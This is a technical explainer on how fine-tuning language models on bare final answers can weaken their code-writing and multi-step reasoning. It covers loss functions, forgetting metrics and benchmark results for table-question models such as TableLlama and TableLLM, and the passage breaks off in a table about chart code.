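# How fine-tuning on direct answers can erode a language model's ability to write executable code and reason in multiple steps

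## What is fine-tuning on direct answers, and what can it damage?

Fine-tuning on direct answers specialises a general language model. An organisation collects questions from its own field, pairs each with a short final answer (a number, a name, a cell from a table), and trains the model further on those pairs. The model usually gets better at similar questions. It may also stop doing things it did before, such as writing a program when a calculation needs one, or working through a problem in steps before giving a result.

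### How a model writes, and what fine-tuning changes

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44, "the" at 0.33 and "your" at 0.15. To produce text, software picks one token from this distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until it picks a special end marker. Everything the model has already written is therefore part of its input for later tokens, and a subtotal it works out along the way is in that input only if the model wrote it down.

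Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. This training alone does not produce a model that answers questions. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a model that continues the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, because such questions often appear in lists. Supervised fine-tuning further trains an existing model to reproduce given responses to given prompts, token by token. After it, the same prompt yields "The capital of France is Paris." The starting model for a round of fine-tuning is the model just before that round, and it has often been through several earlier rounds.

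Training works by lowering a number called the loss. For a prompt $x$ and a response made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is the negative log-probability of each response token, summed:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ for the response tokens before position $t$. A response token that the model predicted with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, while one predicted with probability 0.02 adds about 3.91. Prompt tokens normally add nothing. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a widely used training tool, leaves them out of the sum by default when prompts and responses are supplied separately. Otherwise, the formula is the same as in the first stage of training, but it is applied to different text and usually with much smaller adjustments at each step.

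The loss compares the model's predictions with one particular response, so a different response gets no credit even if it is correct. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a card game in which the player must combine four numbers to reach 24. For 5, 4, 10 and 7, both (7−5)×10+4 and 4+10×(7−5) are correct. If only the first is in the training data, the loss pushes the model away from the second.

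Many organisations use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Removing the matrices restores the original model, but while they are attached they can change what the model writes, including its format.

### One question, three responses

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *TableBench*, a test of question answering over tables, print an airline's fuel figures and ask how much overall operating expenses rose from 2017 to 2018. The table has no column for operating expenses. It gives fuel expense, and the share of operating expense that fuel made up. (The reprint in *RealHiTBench* (2025), another table benchmark, adds that the amounts are in millions of dollars.)

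| Year | Fuel expense ($ millions) | Fuel as share of total operating expense |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9,307 | 24% |
| 2017 | 6,913 | 20% |

A direct answer states the final answer with no written steps and no program: "4,214".

In a chain of thought, the model writes out the intermediate steps in ordinary language before giving the answer. For this question it might read: "Fuel was 24% of operating expense in 2018, so operating expense was 9,307 / 0.24, or about 38,779. For 2017 it was 6,913 / 0.20 = 34,565. The difference is about 4,214."

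A program of thoughts is a program that the model writes and an interpreter runs:

```python
expense_2018 = 9307 / 0.24
expense_2017 = 6913 / 0.20
print(round(expense_2018 - expense_2017))
```

The interpreter prints 4214. The code has to run in a real interpreter. Wu and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which the model writes Python commands and then predicts their output itself. They attributed its disappointing scores to its reliance on these predicted outputs.

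None of the three responses is as exact as it looks, because the percentages are rounded. A share printed as 24% could be anything from 23.5% to 24.5%. The 2017 share is rounded too, so the true rise is between roughly 2,500 and 5,900. A reader can work this out from the steps or the program, but not from "4,214" alone.

Now suppose we train the model on each response in turn. With the direct answer, the loss covers only the few tokens that make up the digits, the comma and the end marker. These include no division steps, so the loss doesn't depend on how the model computes the figure internally. As an invented example, say the starting model tends to begin with words like "To find" and gives the digit 4 a probability of only 0.02 as its first token. If training raises that to 0.9, only 0.1 is left for all other first tokens, including those that lead into a calculation or a program, because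 the probabilities sum to one. Training also raises the probability of the end marker directly after the figure, where an explanation might otherwise have gone.

When the target is a chain of thought, most of the tokens the loss covers are for choosing the columns, doing the two divisions and subtracting. The answer is only a few tokens at the end, and when the model writes them, both totals are already in its input. When the target is a program, the loss covers variable names, operators and figures copied from the table. It doesn't cover the answer, which is computed when the program runs, after the model has finished writing.

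Some newer models, called reasoning models, are trained to write a reasoning trace before every final answer. The trace is a block of steps between an opening and a closing marker. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) represents the output of such a model as a pair $(r, a)$, where $r$ is the trace and $a$ is the answer. Ordinary fine-tuning data contains only $a$, so a model trained on it can reach a low loss by producing the answer alone, as if omitting the trace were part of the task.

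### Why organisations train on direct answers anyway

A lot of this data already exists. Older table datasets such as WikiTableQuestions pair questions with answers that rely heavily on the contents of particular cells. Company records are often similar, containing questions and the figures given in reply, but not the working. Answers can be short even when the problem takes many steps. In Wu and colleagues' data, the average problem takes 6.26 reasoning steps, yet the average answer is less than half as long as the average question.

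Labelling also takes less work when the label is only an answer. To add worked solutions to *ReasonTabQA*, a benchmark of table questions from industry, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models generate them, then extracted the code and ran it through an interpreter. People annotated the answers and, where several solutions were valid, chose the most representative one. This produced 5,523 annotated answers but only 1,932 worked solutions in each of two styles, one with long reasoning and one without. A stronger model could write the missing steps instead, but Twist and colleagues note that this requires extra generation and may be impractical when the data is private, specialised or expensive to extend.

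A model that answers directly also takes less compute to run. Every token requires another pass through the model, so a response of five tokens takes a small fraction of the compute needed for one that runs to thousands. In Pan and colleagues' training data, the responses with long reasoning average 9,366 tokens and the others average 1,321. Even the shorter responses contain a program, so a response with only a number would be far shorter than either average.

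For many uses, these reasons are enough to justify fine-tuning on direct answers. A model used only to look up values in a table has little need to write Python. But the training becomes a problem when the same model gets a question like the one about operating expenses, or when its owner expects it to keep its original general abilities.

### Lost, unused, or never there

The damage is usually called catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities caused by training on new data. In *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) took a version of Meta's open model Llama-2-7B that had already been fine-tuned on general instructions and trained it further on other datasets. Before this training, it scored 40.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Its score fell to 33.5% after training on Open-Platypus,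 another instruction dataset, and to 23.3% after training on sentence simplification instead.

MMLU questions have four options, so 23.3% is about what guessing would give. Fine-tuning on sentence simplification may have erased much of what the model knew about subjects such as law and chemistry, though it is unlikely to have erased everything. A model that kept its knowledge but lost the habit of picking an option could score just as badly, depending on how the test extracts answers from its output, so the score alone doesn't show whether the model lost the knowledge or the habit.

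A model's training loss can also keep falling while a related ability gets worse. Jin and colleagues trained models on their card game with jacks, queens and kings all counting as 10, then tested them with those cards counting as 11, 12 and 13. Accuracy under the changed rule peaked early in training and then declined, while the loss on the original game kept falling, even on held-out test problems. The training responses contained formulas, so this experiment did not test fine-tuning on direct answers.

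Format specialisation is a fine-tuned model's tendency to use the output format of its training data on tasks that need a different one. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. They fine-tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another by answering only "True" or "False". Then they asked it to summarise a news item about Lewis Hamilton winning the Italian Grand Prix. The original model had written a summary, though it wrongly said he won the British Grand Prix, whereas the fine-tuned model wrote "True". After 300 training steps, 90% of its responses to trivia questions were "True" or "False".

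A model that answers "True" when asked for a summary may have lost the ability to summarise, or it may equally have kept the skill and stopped using it. Some researchers call the second case spurious forgetting, where performance falls although the skill is still present and quickly recoverable.

A model may also score badly because it was never good at the task. Wu and colleagues found that small models did markedly worse when they had to answer by writing programs, mainly because too little of their code would run. These models did better with direct answers than with any method that involved steps. Llama-2-7B, with no table training, scored 12.4 overall with a chain of thought and under 3 with programs. If a model like that cannot write a working program after fine-tuning on short answers, the fine-tuning has not taken away much ability.

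The fuel question shows how to distinguish the three explanations. Suppose a fine-tuned model is given the table and told to write a program, but answers "4,100". If the starting model could not write the program either, no ability has been lost. If the starting model could, we can supply the first line of code and let the fine-tuned model continue. If it finishes the program correctly, it still has the ability but is answering in the wrong form. If its code fails, or multiplies where it should divide, that is stronger evidence of real loss, but it is not conclusive, because another prompt or a little retraining might restore the skill.

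In a benchmark paper from January 2026, Pan and colleagues reported that models built specifically for tables were weak at reasoning through programs. They suggested that the likely cause was "a finetuning bias toward direct answer generation". The question is whether training on direct answers reduces a model's ability to write executable code and reason in several steps. Where it seems to, the model may have lost the ability or may only have stopped using it.

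## How can the damage be measured?

Comparing a model's accuracy before and after fine-tuning can miss the damage. When Twist and colleagues fine-tuned the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions, its accuracy on new chemistry questions rose from 28.9% to 54.1%, but the share of responses with a usable reasoning trace fell from 73.0% to zero. Accuracy can also fall for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as a scoring script that searches the wrong part of the response for the answer. To tell these cases apart, we need to know where each response went wrong.

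### Where a response can fail

If a prompt asks for a program to solve the earlier airline question, whose answer is about 4,214, the model can fail in several ways. It may write only "4,214" and no code. It may write sound code but omit the markers that the scoring script uses to find it, so the script has nothing to run. The code may crash. For example, if the model copies the fuel figures with their commas, as in `9,307 / 0.24`, Python reads each one as a pair of values and the later subtraction raises an error. Or the code may run but print 851 because it multiplies by the percentages instead of dividing.

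Each stage has its own measure. The parsing ratio is the share of responses from which the scoring script can extract the final answer or code it needs. The executable code ratio is the share of responses containing code that runs without error, even if the result is wrong. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved by a single generated response. In *Text2Analysis* (2023), a benchmark of data-analysis questions about tables, a response passes only if its code produces exactly the same result as the reference code.

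Two invented models, each answering 100 questions that call for a program, show why pass@1 is not enough:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 60 | 2 |
| Code that the script cannot extract | 5 | 3 |
| Code that crashes | 5 | 15 |
| Code that runs, wrong result | 5 | 55 |
| Code that runs, right result | 25 | 25 |
| **Parsing ratio** | 35% | 95% |
| **Executable code ratio** | 30% | 80% |
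| **Pass@1** | 25% | 25% |

Model A seldom writes code, but 25 of its 30 runnable programs give the right answer. Model B nearly always writes code, but only 25 of its 80 runnable programs give the right answer. Model A's problem looks like format specialisation, and Model B's looks like weak reasoning or programming.

The score also depends on the denominator. *Text2Analysis* describes the executable code ratio as a proportion of the generated code, but its formula divides by all samples. Model A scores 30% by the formula. If we counted only the 40 responses that contain code, it would score 75%, and a model that had almost stopped writing programs could still score well.

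A program can also run and give the right result without calculating anything. For example, a model could work out the answer internally and write `print(4214)`. *Text2Analysis* has one test case per question, so this program would pass. Running it on a second table with different figures would show that it doesn't calculate the answer.

Published scores show failures at the early stages. On chart questions in *RealHiTBench*, the table model Table-LLaVA-7B had an executable code ratio of 1.3% and a pass@1 of zero. In tests by Wu and colleagues, CodeQwen1.5-7B, a model built for code, scored zero on all four types of question when it had to write programs, but 16.8 overall when it wrote out its steps. These zeros seem more likely to come from output that the script could not use than from an inability to program.

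For reasoning models, the equivalent measure is the valid reasoning rate, the share of responses with a complete, non-empty reasoning trace that can be separated from the answer. Twist and colleagues sort the rest into three groups: empty (nothing between the markers), missing (no trace at all) and truncated (the trace starts but never properly ends). They also report accuracy among responses with a valid trace. A valid trace may still be wrong, and the model may not have used it to reach the answer.

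### Splitting accuracy by form

These measures fit together in one equation. Let "form" stand for whatever the task needs, such as a valid trace or a program that runs:

$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{form})\,P(\text{correct}\mid\text{form}) + P(\text{no form})\,P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no form})$$

Twist and colleagues tested the chemistry-trained Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It produced valid traces in 60.2% of responses. Its accuracy was 79.5% overall and 98.4% among responses with a valid trace. The accuracy without one follows:

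$$\frac{0.795 - 0.602 \times 0.984}{0.398} \approx 0.51$$

Responses without a valid trace are correct about half the time (the rounded figures of 60%, 80% and 98% give 53%), but this average combines two groups with very different accuracy. Responses with an empty trace make up 21.7% of the total, and those with a truncated trace make up 18.2%. Truncated responses score zero because they contain no separate final answer. The correct answers without a valid trace, about 20.3% of all responses, must therefore come from the empty-trace group, so the model is about 93% accurate when it skips its reasoning.

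Truncation also accounts for most of the fall in accuracy. Fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy on these problems from 95.3% to 79.5%, a loss of 15.8 percentage points, while the share of responses cut off before they finished rose from 1.6% to 18.2%, or 16.6 points.

A model that leaves its reasoning trace empty may still write out steps in the visible part of its response. The chemistry training responses gave an explanation before the final answer, so the fine-tuned model may have worked through the GSM8K problems there. The valid reasoning rate covers only the marked-off trace, so a study of multi-step reasoning also has to check for steps outside it.

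The 98% and 51% figures come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of losing the trace. Traces may survive mainly on easier questions. Twist and colleagues followed one training run over its last five checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Of the 152 questions with a valid trace and a correct answer at the last checkpoint, about 147 also had both at the first of the five. This overlap would be expected if something about the question, such as its difficulty, determined whether the trace survived, but it could also occur because the weights change little that late in training.

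The test had 256 questions, and the starting model got about 12 of them wrong. After fine-tuning, about 102 questions had no valid trace, and the fine-tuned model got 51% of those right. Even if all 12 of the starting model's errors were among those 102 questions, it would have got 88% of them right, so difficulty can't explain most of the loss. These may still be questions that particularly need a long trace, in which case losing the trace would do less harm on other questions.

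An earlier version of this split comes from research on output formats. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, wanted to know how accurate a model is under a format instruction, such as putting the answer in bold, even when it ignores the instruction and a script cannot find the answer. They started with two quantities: the format-following score $FI$, the percentage of responses in the requested format, and $SysE$, the accuracy when all other responses count as wrong. They then estimated the true accuracy as

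$$EstTrueE = SysE \times \frac{100}{FI}$$

This equals the accuracy among responses in the right format. It is a good estimate for all responses only if the other responses would be right equally often. If we treat a valid trace as the format, the estimate for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K is 98.4%, while its actual accuracy was 79.5%. Do and colleagues' reliability rule sets a minimum format-following score for a given number of questions and margin of error, but it treats the correctly formatted responses as if they were a random sample. With a margin of five points, it would accept the Qwen3-8B estimate at any format-following score above about 9%.

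They defined format bias as the variance of these estimates across formats. For ChatGPT on MMLU, the variance across seven ways of marking the final answer was 235 squared percentage points, a standard deviation of about 15 points. To find out whether fine-tuning had made a model more rigid, we would have to compute the variance before and after fine-tuning.

### Questions lost and questions gained

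An average can also hide losses when a model improves on some questions and gets worse on others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares results question by question. Its forgetting measure $F$ is the share of questions that a model answers correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. Changes from incorrect to correct count as gains.

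On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are luck. Suppose a model that doesn't know the answer picks at random from $k$ options. It will be wrong $k-1$ times for every time it is right, so the share of lucky answers is the share of wrong answers divided by $k-1$. A question counts as forgotten by chance if the model guessed right before training and is wrong afterwards. With $\bar a^{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar a^{\text{post}}$ for accuracy before and after, the correction is

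$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}), \qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\, 0)$$

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and 10% of the questions go from right to wrong. Lucky answers made up 20% / 3, or 6.7%, of all answers before training, and 30% of those, or 2% of all answers, would be wrong afterwards. Corrected forgetting is therefore 10% - 2%, or 8%. Harmon and colleagues give about 6% for this example, which does not follow from their formula. The correction for gains is the same size, so the two corrections cancel out in the net change.

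A small change in average accuracy can hide larger losses and gains. After correction, OpenThinker3-7B, a model trained on reasoning traces, lost 8.4% of questions and gained 9.7%, so its average rose by little more than a percentage point. It lost 16.4% and gained 4.0% on questions about sport and films, but lost 5.6% and gained 20.0% on a group of general-knowledge questions. OpenMath2-8B, a mathematics model, lost 28.8% of questions and gained 4.2%. Its starting model knew the answers to an estimated 54.5%, so OpenMath2-8B lost more than half of what that model knew. Neither OpenThinker3-7B nor OpenMath2-8B was produced by training on direct answers.

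The correction assumes that guesses are random and independent before and after training. If a model always picks C when it guesses, its guesses will be right on the same questions both times. The formula then subtracts too much and understates forgetting.

A model may also seem to have forgotten an answer when only the format of its answers has changed. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, or gave a number where the test required a letter. The measured forgetting then depended heavily on how the script extracted answers. For models given extra pretraining on code, forgetting appeared large with a plain chat prompt and much smaller when the prompt included worked examples.

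Questions with open answers, such as a number or a program, need little correction for guessing. But a model that samples its responses at random, as in Harmon and colleagues' study, can be right on one run and wrong on the next. Running the starting model twice shows how many answers change without any training.

### Ranking options or writing an answer

Many multiple-choice scores come from tests in which the model writes nothing. The software gives the model a question, reads the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token, and counts the most likely letter as the model's answer. These probabilities can all be tiny. In an invented example, a fine-tuned model starts almost every response with "True" and gives "B" a probability of 0.004 and the other three letters 0.001 each. The software records B, and if B is right, the model gets full credit even though it would have written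 "True".

This affects one of the main pieces of evidence that training on tables does no general harm. In *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three 7B models on four existing table datasets and concluded that proper fine-tuning does not necessarily compromise general abilities. Four of their five general tests (MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and the science tests AI2ARC and GPQA) used option probabilities. The fifth, IFEval, required the models to write responses and checked whether they followed instructions such as "answer in JSON".

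The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same model. After training on the TableLLM dataset, Mistral-7B's score rose from 61.2% to 61.4% on MMLU but fell from 58.8% to 29.6% on IFEval. It also lost more than 20 points on IFEval with each of the other three datasets. OLMo's IFEval score changed by less than four points in either direction, and Phi-3's improved with every dataset. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting models. Many questions in MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA take several steps of calculation, but the models never had to write those steps out, because the software read only the probabilities of the answer options. None of the five tests checks whether a model can write a working program either, so the conclusion about general abilities does not cover writing out steps or code.

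Deng and colleagues were also lenient about format in their table tests. Because fine-tuned models might not follow layout instructions, the researchers used another model, Claude Haiku 3.5, to extract the answers from whatever the models wrote. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can answer correctly, but it hides formatting failures.

Scoring a model by the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters can also understate the model's knowledge. The 4B version of Phi-3 beat the 7B version on AI2ARC, and Deng and colleagues suggest that the larger model may tend not to begin its response with the answer, which distorts the letter probabilities. If so, training on short answers could raise a score simply by making the model more likely to begin with a letter.

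Harmon and colleagues had their models write out reasoning before choosing a letter. They mostly found low to moderate forgetting, less than earlier research had led them to expect. This method gives stronger evidence than option probabilities, but the score still depends only on the final letter. They also did not test models trained on direct answers.

### What the common benchmarks ask for

Benchmarks differ in whether a model can pass without writing steps or code:

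| Benchmark | Task | Can a bare answer pass? |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Complete a Python function from a description | No |
| MBPP | Write a short Python function from a brief instruction | No |
| EvalPlus | The same tasks as HumanEval and MBPP, with more tests | No |
| CRUXEval | Predict the output of a short function, or find an input that gives a stated output | Yes |
| GSM8K | Solve a school word problem that takes several steps of arithmetic | Yes |
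| MATH | Solve a competition mathematics problem | Yes |

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a fall of two percentage points is about three problems. EvalPlus adds tests to catch programs that pass the original ones but fail on other inputs. *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (Abed, Lukic and colleagues, 2025) reports that the small model Phi-2 scored 45.7% on HumanEval with the original tests and 40.9% with the extra ones. On MBPP, the extra tests lowered its score from 62.7% to 51.6%.

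*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can follow code, which is a different skill from writing it. It uses 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long. One function removes any "a"s from the end of a string and then any "e"s. Given "xxxxaaee", GPT-4 answered "xxxx". The correct output is "xxxxaa", because the string still ends in "e" when the function checks for "a"s.

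Fine-tuning can improve a model's ability to write code without a similar gain in its ability to follow code. WizardCoder 34B, a fine-tuned version of Code Llama 34B, scored 73.2% on HumanEval, up from 53.7% for its starting model, but Gu and colleagues found no significant improvement on CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can predict what code does. CRUXEval is therefore useful for testing a model that has stopped writing programs, because a model that still does well on it has kept at least some of its understanding of code. The test should allow written reasoning steps, since GPT-4's score on predicting outputs rose from 63% to 81% with a chain of thought.

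Evaluations on GSM8K and MATH usually check only the final answer. A model that stops writing steps loses points only on the problems it then gets wrong, so evaluators also need to count how many responses contain any steps.

### What a fair comparison keeps the same

Training on tables may have caused Table-LLaVA-7B's executable code ratio of only 1.3%, or its starting model may have done no better. Earlier table models differed in both starting model and training data, so nobody could tell which was responsible for the results. Deng and colleagues designed their study around this problem, training the same three models on every dataset.

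This still does not isolate the effect of the response's form. Deng and colleagues attribute the good table-answering results from fine-tuning on the TableLLM data to the reasoning in its answers. But the datasets also differ in their questions, tables and size, and any of these differences could affect the results.

A direct test would turn one set of questions and answers into three training sets: one with only the answers, one with a chain of thought before each answer, and one with programs that produce the answers. A separate copy of the same starting model would then be fine-tuned on each set, with the same settings. The settings matter because training that changes the weights only slightly may do little damage whatever the data. Deng and colleagues tried eight learning rates, which control the size of each weight adjustment, and found that a very low one worked best. In Twist and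 colleagues' tests, valid traces disappeared faster at higher learning rates.

The test prompts must also be the same for all three models and the starting model. One prompt should leave the form of the response open, and another should ask for steps or a program. If only the model trained on bare answers stops writing programs when asked for them, the form of its training responses is the likely cause. But bare answers contain far fewer tokens than worked solutions, so training sets with the same number of questions still differ in how much text the models learn from. Repeating the comparison with equal numbers of response tokens would show whether this difference affects the results.

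## Have models trained to answer table questions lost the ability to write programs?

Pan and colleagues based their suggestion about direct answers on tests of 29 models, all of which had to answer the ReasonTabQA questions by writing Python. Two of the three models built for tables did very badly. The researchers ran no experiment to test their explanation, but we can check much of it against their results and those of earlier benchmarks.

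ReasonTabQA has 5,523 questions about 1,932 tables from 30 industries, 1,101 of them in Chinese and 831 in English. An easy question asks for a value in the table, such as corporate income tax revenue in 2021. A hard one might ask for the annual growth rates of two kinds of trade between 2010 and 2023, and which grew faster. These are some of the scores, as percentages of questions answered correctly:

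| Model | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| TableLlama-7B (for tables) | 13.23 | 15.58 | 12.14 |
| TableLLM-7B (for tables) | 13.50 | 17.49 | 12.08 |
| TableGPT2-7B (for tables) | 42.05 | 53.45 | 39.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.24 | 39.12 | 32.02 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning trace | 40.97 | 52.07 | 37.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.86 | 13.90 | 11.39 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview (best score) | 67.58 | 74.64 | 64.80 |

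TableGPT2-7B is also a table model, yet it beat Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (37.74%), a general model ten times its size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model trained on the long reasoning traces of a larger one, scored lowest. So a model can score this low without any training on direct answers.

### What the test asked for

Every model received the same prompt, with instructions to describe an approach in words and then write one block of Python that reads the table from a file and prints the answer. Two of the instructions conflict, because one requires the pandas function `read_csv` and the other forbids converting the data to a DataFrame, which is what `read_csv` returns.

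A model that answers directly has little chance under these conditions. The prompt contains a file path and a description of the table, and one printed reasoning trace contains the phrase "the sample data", which suggests that models saw only some of the rows. If so, a model could not add up a long column without running code. It is also unclear whether a correct answer without code would have counted. Pan and colleagues describe the scoring as strict matching in one place and as judgement by another language model elsewhere, and neither description covers answers given without code.

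The paper analyses failures only for Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, where wrong file paths caused about 24% of the errors. It gives no executable code ratio for the table models and no count of their responses without code, so it is unclear whether TableLlama stopped writing programs or wrote bad ones.

The scores by difficulty are weak evidence about what TableLlama lost. It answered only 15.6% of easy questions correctly, although these need no calculation, which suggests it lost more than the ability to reason in several steps. Both TableLlama and Llama-3.1-8B scored about a fifth lower on hard questions than on easy ones. TableLlama's problem therefore affects lookups about as much as long calculations, as we would expect if most of its responses contained no usable program. Trouble reading the tables would produce the same pattern, though, and TableLlama scored 17.7% on English questions but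 only 10.0% on Chinese ones.

HiTab, a set of questions about tables with nested headers, gives a better clue. Deng and colleagues list TableLlama's score on it, as reported by the model's developers, as 64.7%. When Pan and colleagues ran the same model on HiTab with their Python prompt, it scored 23.7%, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.2%. TableLlama's training data included HiTab questions, so 64.7% overstates how well it answers unfamiliar ones, and the two teams may have scored answers differently. On WikiTableQuestions, which the developers kept out of the training data, the gap is smaller, with a reported score of 35.0% and a score of 25.7% with the Python prompt. Even so, TableLlama seems able to answer many HiTab questions that it gets wrong when the prompt asks for Python.

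TableLlama is also inflexible about answer format on tasks that involve no code. On TabFact, where the model judges whether a table supports a statement, it scored 82.5%. On InfoTabs, a similar task with different tables, Deng and colleagues quote a score of 2.85%. Guessing among a few labels would score much higher, so most of its answers were probably in the wrong format. The model looks specialised to the format it was trained on, but we can't tell from these scores whether it could write programs before its table training.

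### What the models started from, and what they learned from

Two sets of models share the name TableLLM. One team fine-tuned a version of Code Llama, Meta's programming model, to make the TableLLM in ReasonTabQA, which this report calls TableLLM-7B. Wu and colleagues gave the same name to five models they trained for TableBench. The training sets for Wu and colleagues' models and for TableLlama are also both called TableInstruct.

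| Model | Starting model | Training responses |
|---|---|---|
| TableLlama-7B | LongLoRA 7B, a version of Llama 2 7B that accepts longer inputs | Labels, short answers, sentences and tables |
| TableLLM-7B | CodeLlama 7B Instruct | Answers, at least some with an explanation |
| TableBench's TableLLM models | DeepSeek-Coder-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and three others | Written steps, programs, and a hybrid of the two |

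TableLlama fits the direct-answer description well. Its developers trained it on about two million examples. According to *TableLlama* (2023), the tasks include naming the type of data in a column, adding rows to an incomplete table and answering questions. The survey *Large Language Model for Table Processing* (2024) describes the responses as answers in ordinary language, descriptions of tables, finished tables, or text and tables together, and its list does not include programs. For TabFact questions, the whole response is one word, such as "entailed".

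TableLLM-7B is a less obvious case. Deng and colleagues print one of its training questions, which asks how many works the writer Leyla Erbil published. The response gives the answer, 11, and then explains that it comes from counting the entries in the "Name" column. The explanation comes too late to help, because the model has already given a number by the time it writes about counting. Training on such responses could therefore also teach a model to answer before working anything out, though it would not teach it to stop after the answer.

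TableGPT2-7B's starting model, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, is much newer than those of the other two table models. This may contribute as much to its lead over them as its table training does.

The same problem affects the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, which beat TableLlama by 20 points. Meta released Llama 3.1 a year after Llama 2, and none of the three table models in ReasonTabQA were built on Llama 3.1. The 20 points therefore include a year's progress in general models. To isolate the effect of table training, Pan and colleagues would also have needed to test LongLoRA 7B and CodeLlama 7B Instruct, but neither is among their 29 models.

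### Program scores before and after table training

TableBench, from 2024, comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. Wu and colleagues asked each model the same questions in three ways, requesting a direct answer, written steps, and a program. Except on chart questions, the score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the wording of the final answer overlaps with the reference answer. For programs, the final answer is whatever the code prints.

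| Model | Direct answer | Written steps | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 16.98 | 12.36 | 2.76 |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | 17.01 | 12.30 | 8.85 |
| StructLM-7B | 12.06 | 17.06 | 8.3 |
| StructLM-13B | 11.52 | 16.35 | 0.21 |
| CodeLlama-34B-Instruct | 21.60 | 20.24 | 2.88 |
| StructLM-34B | 0.60 | 16.93 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct | 13.82 | 13.10 | 28.8 |
| TableLLM-DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 27.98 | 37.76 | 17.1 |
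| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.47 | 16.76 | 14.8 |
| TableLLM-Llama3.1-8B | 27.19 | 35.29 | 25.7 |

TableLlama started from LongLoRA 7B, which, like Llama2-7B-Chat, derives from Llama 2 7B. If LongLoRA 7B was about as weak at writing programs as Llama2-7B-Chat, it had less than three points to lose. TableLLM-7B started from CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, which had somewhat more to lose but still scored only 8.85.

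StructLM is a family of models built on Code Llama for tables and other structured data. At 7B, its program score is about the same as Code Llama's. Its score with written steps is almost five points higher, and its score with direct answers is five points lower. A bias towards direct answers should have had the opposite effect. But the score for written steps depends only on the final answer, so StructLM may have gained points without writing any steps.

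The larger StructLM models show how unreliable such comparisons are. StructLM-13B scored only 0.21 with programs, but Wu and colleagues did not test the 13B version of Code Llama, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning lowered the score. StructLM-34B scored higher than Code Llama-34B with programs (11.6 against 2.88) but far lower with direct answers (0.60 against 21.60). It scored 16.93 when it wrote out its steps, which shows it could answer some of the questions, so the 0.60 probably reflects answers that the scoring script could not find. Wu and colleagues suggest that StructLM understands tables well but follows instructions poorly, perhaps because its training used a different instruction format. Code Llama's scores are odd too, since the 34B version did worse with programs than the 7B version.

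DeepSeek-Coder-7B had the clearest drop in program score, from 28.8 to 17.1 after training on TableBench's data, while its score with written steps rose from 13.10 to 37.76. The training data included programs, so training on direct answers cannot fully explain the drop. The paper identifies the starting model only as "DeepSeekCoder-7B", so it may not be the Instruct version in the table.

Nor did the model get worse at every kind of program:

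| Type of question | DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct | TableLLM-DeepSeek-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 48.98 | 7.12 |
| Numerical reasoning | 34.66 | 14.61 |
| Data analysis | 18.17 | 21.04 |
| Drawing charts | 18.00 | 30.00 |

The fine-tuned model could still write Python, since it improved from 9 to 15 correct out of 50 on drawing charts, which requires code. Its big losses were on fact checking, where it scored 69.23 with written steps but 7.12 with programs. It evidently could answer those questions, so the problem was in writing the program, running it or printing the result in the expected words. Wu and colleagues don't say which.

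The effect also depended on the starting model. The same data raised Llama 3.1 8B's program score from 14.8 to 25.7. It raised CodeQwen1.5-7B's from zero to 14.2, perhaps only because the model learned to format its code so the script could extract it. DeepSeek-Coder-7B started with a far higher program score than either of them, so its score had more room to fall.

### Code for charts

The chart questions in *RealHiTBench*, about 154 of them to judge by its percentages, allow a similar comparison. Three of its table models can be set beside a general model that is either their starting model or a close relative:

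| Table model | Code runs | Chart right | General model | Code runs | Chart right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
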